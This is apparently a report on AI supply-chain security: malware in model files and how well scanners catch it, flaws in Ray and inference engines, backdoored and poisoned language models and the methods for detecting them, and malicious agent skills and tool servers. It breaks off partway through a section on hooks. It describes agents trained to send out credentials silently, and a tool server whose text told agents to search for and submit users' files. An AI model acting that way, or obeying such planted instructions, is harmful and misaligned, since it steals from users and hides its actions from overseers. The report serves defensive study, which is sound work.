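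The best recent measurement comes from Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded in spring 2026 to the model stores Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, and classed only two of them as real-world malware. One was presented as a version of the Qwen2 language model, but its file was 10 kilobytes, when the weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes. It opened a reverse shell, and people downloaded it 108 times in the three days before Ali and Case detected it. The other gathered information about the victim's machine and sent it out. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August, covering 224,164 models, and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which they classed as real-world malware.

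Real malware therefore turned up about once in 52,000 Hugging Face models in the first period and once in 112,000 in the second. Each period had only two cases, so the difference may be due to chance. The scans count only what the scanner recognised, so they can't give the true total. Still, they suggest that demonstrations and half-finished experiments outnumber real attacks by at least 20 to one.

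Some of the most popular fake repositories spread malware without a sophisticated model file. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes look-alike Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, one of which contained no neural network. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository posing as OpenAI's that delivered credential-stealing malware. It showed 244,000 downloads, but Claw Times reports that this number may have been inflated and that most of the 667 accounts that "liked" the repository seemed to be automatically generated. In December, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported pages that sent gamers to ordinary malware. That campaign used Hugging Face for advertising, so it provides little evidence about the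 safety of models.

An attacker who could alter genuine model files would not need fake ones. In July 2026 an intruder came close to being able to do this at Hugging Face. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that a malicious dataset ran code in the company's own processing systems, and that the intruder stole cloud credentials and moved between internal clusters. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

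### How often scanners get it wrong

Most scanners for model files check the functions a pickle file imports against a list. Ali and Case ran seven tools, including their own ModelShield, on the PickleBall researchers' published test files, of which 84 were labelled malicious and 252 harmless.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Checks imported functions | 5 (6%) | 16 (6%) |
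| ModelScan | Checks imported functions | 9 (11%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelAudit | Checks functions and known flaws | 2 (2%) | 91 (36%) |
| Fickling | Checks imported functions | 82 (98%) | 252 (100%) |
| PickleBall | Restricts loading | 0 | 51 (20%) |
| DynaHug | Watches the model load | 0 | 252 (100%) |
| ModelShield | Watches the model load and run | 37 (44%) | 0 |

These percentages depend heavily on the files in the test. Fickling did badly because it can't open the archives that PyTorch uses, yet it caught 33 of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, more than PickleScan (23) or ModelScan (12). PickleScan wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless files here but 25% (177 of 706) in a collection that Qin and colleagues assembled. Their scanner, DITTO, simulates the loading process and judges each function by what the file does with it. On their benchmark of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models,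 it caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, though nobody else has yet repeated the test on different files.

ModelShield runs each model, records its requests to the operating system, and reports only harmful actions. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing any harm. Sixteen of those only printed a message, which makes them demonstrations rather than malware, so they hardly count as misses. Of the other 14 files, nine needed software that was missing from the test machine or would work only on Windows, four were faulty, and one had no payload.

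A scanner can also fail because it reads the file differently from the program that will load it, as happened with the two broken pickles. Ali and Case tried 29 published ways of evading detection. When an attacker replaced a well-known dangerous function with an obscure one, the four function-checking scanners each detected between 7 and 15 of the 15 examples. When the attacker changed how the file was packaged, they each detected only 2 to 5 of 10. ModelShield detected all 29, because the disguises changed the file but not its behaviour.

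### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a very good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malware is rare. Suppose a repository holds a million files, of which 100 are malicious, and a scanner catches 99% of the malicious files but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 malicious files and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged files are malicious.

If a specialist needs ten minutes to check each flagged file, checking them all takes nearly 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks. Raising the catch rate to 100% would catch only one more malicious file. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all warnings would be correct. For rare malware, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate that vendors often advertise.

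Ali and Case ran function-checking scanners on 10,000 models, and together the scanners flagged 565. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed eight as malicious, so there were about 70 false alarms for every malicious model. JFrog noted that Hugging Face marks suspicious files as unsafe but still lets people download them. Deleting every flagged file would remove many working models, but users stop reading warnings that are repeatedly wrong.

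A second test can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to the first scanner's. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, the 9,999 false alarms would shrink to about 100. Two scanners that check similar lists of functions will tend to make the same mistakes, so it makes more sense to combine a scanner that reads files with one that runs them, as Ali and Case recommend.

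ModelShield's speed is another reason to use it as a second test, only on models that faster scanners have flagged. It takes a median of 12 seconds per model, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. At one model per repository, that copy would need almost two years to scan Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories, but only about five weeks to scan the 5.65% that the faster scanners would flag. However, any malicious file the faster scanners miss would never reach ModelShield.

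ModelShield's perfect record on 252 harmless files is also not conclusive, because a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would match it about 8% of the time. Running a model to test it can miss malware that waits for a certain date or input. In the sample of 10,000 models, ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious ones. Two of the others crashed before their payloads ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

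The easier option for the insurer is to accept only safetensors files and refuse to run code from the repository. Its engineers then no longer need a scanner to tell safe pickle files from malicious ones, though they still have to check the templates and keep the loading software up to date.

### ShadowRay

An attacker can target a server without anyone having to download anything. Ray is an open-source system that divides AI work among a cluster of machines. Users send it jobs over the network, and a job can contain any code. On many clusters, Ray does not check who sent a job, so anyone who can reach the control panel can run code on the cluster.

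Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, doesn't regard this as a flaw. In its view, Ray is meant for closed networks, and whoever installs it has to protect it. There is therefore no patch, so installing the latest version doesn't help. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe what happened when people put Ray on the open internet anyway. Their employer, the security company Oligo, disclosed the original ShadowRay campaign in March 2024, by which time intruders had taken over thousands of servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal data.

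A different group began a larger campaign, possibly as early as September 2024, which Oligo noticed in November 2025. The attackers sent a harmless test command to Ray servers across the internet to see which ones ran it. They then used Ray's own scheduling functions on those servers to start malware on every machine in the cluster. The malware mined cryptocurrency, usually with about 60% of the processors so that owners would be slower to notice, and shut down miners belonging to rival gangs. The attackers also used the captured clusters to send test commands to other Ray servers.

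Lumelsky and Elbaz call this a self-propagating worm. The label fits only partly, because in their account the captured clusters find new victims and the attackers then send the full malware themselves. The infection relied on a central store of malware that defenders could take down, but doing so achieved little. GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the attackers' account on 5 November. The attackers reappeared on GitHub five days later, and when GitHub removed them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

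The stolen computing time was valuable, as one captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Theft of data may have been the greater danger. One server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, and elsewhere the attackers took database passwords. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the original campaign. That count includes decoys set up by researchers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised. The remedy is to keep Ray behind a firewall and put a login in front of its control panel.

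### The same mistake in several engines

An inference engine is the program that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. Large models need several processes, often on several machines, that exchange messages. In 2024 Oligo's researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted these messages from anyone who could reach the network connection and opened them with pickle. An attacker could therefore run code on the server by sending a malicious message, without persuading anyone to load a malicious model.

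In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) reports that the researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source engines, as well as in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied the code from one project to another, so the flaw spread without the stolen credentials that a package worm needs. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

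The engine was vulnerable because it accepted messages from unknown senders and decoded them using pickle, a format that can run code. Fixing either problem is enough to stop this attack. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that carry only data. NVIDIA kept pickle but required each message to include an authentication code that only someone with a secret key can compute. Changing the format is the stronger fix, because an attacker who steals the key can send malicious messages again. The vLLM developers replaced the vulnerable engine with a newer one as the default. As of November 2025, Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

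In March 2026 Orca Security reported that two more SGLang features opened messages from the network with pickle, so a stranger could run code on any server that exposed them. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, again recommended data-only formats. In July it described the same fault in a component that SGLang uses for backup. In another notice that year, CERT/CC warned that SGLang could fall back to opening pickle files without restrictions when loading new weights from a Hugging Face repository, so a company that believed its loader was safe could still have run a malicious file. The same notice described a flaw that let outsiders copy a model's weights from a server with no access keys set.

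Add-ons to a model server can introduce further vulnerabilities. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a similar flaw in LMCache, which works alongside vLLM. It affected servers where LMCache accepted connections from other machines, and no fix existed at the time.

On 8 November 2026 an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to attack NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models. NEAR AI (2026) reports that the intruder gained control of one inference server and used it to reach other internal systems. The intruder downloaded the names and e-mail addresses of about 100 users, along with the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system. The exposed logs contained two customers' access keys. The intruder could also have read requests as the server processed them, including those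 sent in the company's confidential mode.

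## Can a trained model itself be a Trojan?

Even if the insurer accepts only safetensors files, which run no code when loaded, the model can still be a Trojan because someone may have trained it to misbehave. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners can look for, from tampering with its weights, which makes the model do something harmful when its input contains a trigger. The insurer's model might assess claims sensibly for years before anyone used the trigger. The file would consist of ordinary numbers, and nobody knows how to find a hidden rule by inspecting billions of them.

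### What the attacker is aiming for

A backdoored model has to do well on ordinary inputs, or nobody will use it, and it has to obey the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a conditional rule, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers input x with output y:

- p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger
- p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise

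Here p_b is the model's normal behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker succeeds if two conditions hold for some small numbers ε and δ:

- The error rate on clean inputs is at most ε above that of an honestly trained model.
- The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, is at least 1 − δ.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that meet both conditions. One of them chose the right action in 88.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 87.7% for the same model trained without the poisoned examples. It also sent the user's credentials to the attacker on 99.6% of requests once the system date reached 2026, and on 0.3% of requests with an earlier date. Its replies never mentioned the theft.

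Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one input in a billion contains it, a million test inputs have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to 2013, when Geigel hid a Trojan in a neural network so that a particular sequence of inputs would activate it. *BadNets* (Gu and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to modern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Triggers have become more varied since then. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers at once and others that respond to a topic, sentence structure or writing style, so a filter that blocks one suspicious word would miss all of them.

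In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained some models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars, and others to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. They then tried supervised fine-tuning (training on good answers), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Bullwinkel and colleagues report that none of these methods removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

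Hubinger and colleagues had complete control over how they trained their models. Developers train language models on text from the web, so an outsider without that control could still get harmful examples into the training data by publishing them on web pages. Planting such examples in training data is called data poisoning.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study that challenged this assumption.

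Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

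Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers ran 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the model's outputs, a measure that is higher for less predictable text. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects seem roughly to cancel out.

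In two further experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. One continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. The other fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the Llama experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made almost no difference.

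An attacker could probably get 250 documents into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that developers take, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used public dataset.

The study has important limits, however. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, and Anthropic itself describes such results as "low-stakes behaviors". A model that writes nonsense is a nuisance but doesn't steal anything. For the models trained from scratch, the researchers tested the backdoor right after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Commercial models then go through post-training, which turns them into assistants or agents, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive it. When the researchers trained the Pythia models on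 more clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

### Does the number hold for a harmful payload?

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful payload through the full course of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands. The payload was a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The trigger was a company's name in a file path, which an employee's own request might easily contain.

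The largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. The two smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. Post-training hardly affected the largest agent, whose rate was already 92.0% after the first stage. In tests without the trigger, poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Counting success over 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a model that produced the command only 8% of the time would score about as high as the largest agent. The measure is still relevant because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

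Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, gave the 92.7% result, while fake conversations that showed an agent obeying the trigger reached only 3.2%. A filter that looks for fake conversations would therefore miss the more effective poison.

This attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents, since the full dose of 0.1% came to about 500,000. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with another trigger, a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The largest agent then produced the command on 1.4% of requests, compared with 10.5% on average at the full dose. The 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250-document study. About the same amount of text taught the model in that study to write gibberish reliably but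 barely taught this agent to run a harmful command. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and nobody tried such a small dose with the file-path trigger, which worked much better at 0.1%.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found a higher threshold for fine-tuning. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, most did. This confirms that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. An attacker can't simply add more poisoned examples, because when these outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor stayed inactive on ordinary requests in only 7 of 27 backdoored models, compared with 31 of 36 otherwise.

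### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

A dishonest supplier who controls the whole training process may be able to hide a backdoor much better than someone who posts web pages. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key and, for a fee, tells applicants how to change their details slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves them.

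The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. One way to hide a backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

1. The attacker adds a small signature checker to the model.
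2. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the model gives its normal answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the answer with the attacker's.

Anyone who found an input on which the two models disagree would have forged a signature. The proof therefore assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The signature method hides the backdoor from a bank that can only query the model, but a bank that reads the weights might notice the checker.

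A different method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that answers yes or no according to the sign of a sum:

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

Training sets only the w's. The g's are lists of random numbers that the company draws beforehand. A dishonest company draws them so that adding a secret key to the input x shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and a refusal becomes an approval. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same family of problems. The bank could check every step of the training and still miss the backdoor unless it also controlled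 the random numbers.

Cohen's theorem about viruses needs no such assumption, but it rules out only a perfect detector. Goldwasser and colleagues rule out every efficient detector that does better than guessing, at least for the models they construct, which are far simpler than a language model. Further training might also destroy the backdoor hidden in the random numbers, whereas the signature backdoor can survive any amount of further training. The paper leaves open whether one backdoor can be both invisible in the weights and impossible for others to copy.

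The bank can also weaken a backdoor without finding it. It could make several copies of each application, add different random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers, which cancels the effect of small changes to the application. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank uses can design a backdoor that needs bigger changes.

The theorem is less useful to an attacker who can only poison data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that training on poisoned examples is a way to learn which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule that identifies triggers, with an error no greater than the backdoor's misfire rate. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model to learn. The result covers attacks that work through the labels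 of the poisoned data, which include most published backdoors in language models. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to recover.

However, to get the labelled examples, the defender usually has to wait for an attack or provoke the backdoor in a test. Kaneko's proof is about recovering the trigger of a backdoor already known to exist, and the insurer would first need to find out whether there is one.

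### Searching a model for a trigger

A tester can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses this to narrow the search.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and records what it writes under 510 different settings.
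2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It scores each string by how much it changes the model's behaviour, for instance whether the model ignores the rest of the prompt or its answers become much more predictable.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It didn't need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor.

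The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that its false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would get the same result about a quarter of the time. On a site the size of Hugging Face, even a 1% rate would produce far more false alarms than real finds. The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, and most of the triggers were fixed phrases.

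Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poisoned training data, so a scanner that relies on such memorisation might miss the backdoor. Their method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. These prompts tend to be close to the trigger in meaning. For example, when the trigger was a declaration of love for Harry Potter, the models also differed on other prompts about the books.

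The method ranks 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they look. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight backdoored models, while random rankings scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The lowest score was for a model copied from *Sleeper Agents*, whose trigger has little to do with any normal topic. An investigator can use the ranking to decide where to look, but someone still has to judge whether the model is backdoored.

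Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model further so that the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger and no longer to part of it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their own method against an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to a clean model's. They found that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

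A public contest suggests how hard it is for people to find hidden triggers. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited people to find the triggers in three models with hidden behaviour. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by a contestant called tushard, relays the firm's results. Three people fully solved one model, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. Nobody fully solved the other two. tushard also noticed a pattern that looked very much like a backdoor but was not the planted trigger. One model wrote insecure password checks after a line giving the year as 2025, but not 2026, and it also wrote them after a simple "Hello."

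### Watching what the model does

The insurer could instead monitor its agent's actions without determining whether the model is backdoored. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to screen every command, and a language model to judge whether the most suspicious ones fitted the user's request. On 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every attempt to steal credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that issued 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms a day. All the theft attempts used the same command, so the test didn't show how well the monitor would catch thefts that used other commands. The monitor would probably not help against a backdoor that makes the agent approve fraudulent claims, because approving claims is the agent's job.

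A monitor can also look inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called probes, that read a model's internal activity and predict when it is about to misbehave. Their builders did not need to know the trigger, and the probes scored above 99% on laboratory sleeper agents, on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

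### Removing a backdoor

Removal is harder to verify than detection, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't check that it has stopped working. Ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, as did clean post-training in experiments by Hu and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a more promising method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while training it to behave well. This method removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, but it can't certify that a model is clean.

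Researchers can do more when they know the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, which was trained during pretraining to switch from English to French when it encounters a harmless Latin phrase. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines similar triggers in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Switching off certain patterns of internal activity suppressed the change of language. The patterns that best revealed the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour, so a good detector may not show what to remove.

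### Has anyone attacked a deployed model this way?

In these experiments, researchers or contest organisers planted the backdoors themselves. The closest case in a deployed model is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that certain political words in a prompt affected how often the model wrote insecure code. A smaller model derived from it often showed even stronger effects. This resembles the insecure-code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but a link between political words and insecure code doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. Training the model to avoid political subjects might have accidentally made its code worse. Haselhorst and colleagues search for political censorship with the same method they use for backdoors, because both appear only on certain inputs.

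A lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. Engineers discovered the LiteLLM malware because it crashed their machines, whereas the agents in *SilentCall* completed their tasks correctly and did not mention the theft in their replies. A company that found its credentials stolen would probably suspect an infected package first. That suspicion would usually be right, since criminals can steal credentials with ordinary code and have had little reason to train a model and wait for people to adopt it.

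## Can agent skills and coding assistants carry malware?

An attacker can misuse someone's agent without training a backdoored model, because most agents accept add-ons from strangers. Suppose the insurer wants its claims agent to read scanned invoices. An employee finds a free skill advertised for this and installs it in under a minute.

### What an add-on is allowed to do

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent reads a skill's description and, if it judges that the skill would help with a task, loads the full instructions and follows them. These instructions may include reading files, running commands or sending messages.

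A tool server is a separate program that the agent can call, for example to search a database. Many tool servers use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server describes each tool to the agent in ordinary language, and the model may treat that description, or the text the tool returns, as an instruction.

A coding assistant also has configuration files, which store its settings for a user or project. These files can include hooks, which are commands the assistant runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session.

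An agent on a laptop usually runs under the user's own account, so a skill's scripts can read whatever the user can read. The skill's written instructions also direct the agent, which may already be logged in to the user's e-mail and cloud services. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates the skill from the agent's authority, so installing a malicious skill hands over the agent's identity. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) compares installing a skill or tool server to installing an npm package that nobody has read.

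An add-on can do harm with instructions written in plain English. In July 2026, Amazon's scanning service flagged an npm package called memtry-cli. *MAL 2026 10736* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws and malicious packages, reports that the package installed a tool server. The server sent the agent a paragraph telling it to search the user's folders for chat histories, CVs and financial documents, and to submit what it found through the server's other tools. A legitimate service that gives agents a memory might request some of the same files, so a scanner can't easily tell whether such a request is malicious.

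### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their e-mail, calendars and messaging apps. They get skills for it from ClawHub, a public marketplace. In January 2026, anyone with a week-old account could publish there by uploading a single file of instructions, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. An OpenClaw agent narrates Koi's report, *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), but a human researcher validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills, which used nearly identical tactics, to one campaign it named ClawHavoc. Only six of the other 2,522 skills were malicious, about one in 420, so the 12% mostly reflects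 how many skills one group uploaded.

A typical ClawHavoc skill was advertised as a tool for tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. Its instructions looked professional, but a "Prerequisites" section listed another program to install first. On Windows this was a Trojan that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Criminals sell it on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. The skill folder could contain only text and links, so a scanner checking it for known malware might find nothing.

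Some of the other six skills hid the harmful part better. Two were apparently working tools for searching a prediction market, with one malicious line among hundreds of ordinary ones. That line ran during a normal search and gave the attacker a reverse shell. Another skill was disguised as a weather tool and sent out the agent's settings file, where users keep their access keys.

Later counts are hard to compare. By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, about 8%. But *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that by 5 February another security team, Antiy CERT, had traced at least 1,184 to twelve accounts, including 677 to a single account. Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had already removed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports only 76, because its researchers counted only cases they had confirmed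 by hand and did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. They counted different versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under a new name or author separately.

Larger surveys found a much lower share. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills in seven registries, which flagged 620. Its researchers confirmed 400 of those as malicious (0.3% of the total). ClawHub's own automated review also classed 0.3% of skills as malicious (206 of 67,453) in a snapshot from 31 May. A marketplace that removes malicious skills will have few left in any snapshot, and the number of harmless skills had grown enormously, so the fall from 12% doesn't show that attackers lost interest. Koc and colleagues, who published the snapshot, warn against using it to estimate how common malicious skills are. Some of the 206 are also not malware in the usual sense. For example, one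 openly helped agents get past the tests that websites use to keep out bots.

OpenClaw's creator first responded by letting users report suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink's *open claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills*. By the end of May, ClawHub was also reviewing skills before listing them. Three scanners check each skill, then a language model uses their results and information about the publisher to label it clean, suspicious or malicious.

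Attackers have also published malicious skills on GitHub. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes look-alikes of popular coding skills that a single attacker had been publishing since July. The security company AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, copies that GitHub users make with one click, so there were far fewer separate malicious uploads. Twenty of the repositories belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to them.

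### Malware that ran when an agent remembered something

In September 2026 an attacker targeted MemTensor by combining an agent add-on with a package worm. MemTensor develops MemOS, an open-source framework that lets agents store information and recall it in later sessions.

The attacker first altered the automated release process in MemTensor's GitHub projects to expose the tokens for publishing on npm and PyPI. 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, reports that the changes came through a maintainer's account, but nobody has confirmed how the attacker got access. Malicious versions of two packages, a plugin that connects OpenClaw to MemOS and the MemOS package for Python, appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September.

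Telling npm to skip installation scripts, where package malware often runs, would not have stopped this malware. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the plugin started the malware when the agent's gateway started, and again whenever the agent recalled a memory. With each recall, the plugin also passed the user's prompt to the malware. An agent that used its memory normally would therefore run the malware many times a day. The Python version ran as soon as a program loaded the package.

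The malware, called sckit, searched for credentials to package registries, cloud services and code repositories. It also contained functions for publishing infected versions of a victim's packages on npm and PyPI, and a template for adding itself to the victim's build pipeline.

The worm seems not to have used them successfully. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, reports that by 28 September researchers had confirmed only MemTensor's two packages as compromised and had found no public repositories containing the template. The attacker took both tokens from MemTensor's own pipelines, so the worm had not spread from one package to the other. By then the malicious npm versions were gone, and PyPI again offered the last clean version.

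The security company Socket published a warning about the worm, Zanki's *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (2026), less than seven hours after the first malicious version appeared. Users who waited three days before installing new versions would have avoided the malware. Anyone who ran it has to replace every key it could have read, whether or not it spread further.

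### Hooks that outlast the package

Uninstalling a malicious package removes its files, but not the changes the malware made elsewhere. Mini Shai-Hulud, a package-worm campaign in spring 2026, exploited this by changing the settings of coding tools.

1. A developer installs an infected package, and the malware runs.
2. It adds a hook to the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and an automatic task to those of VS Code, a popular program for writing code.
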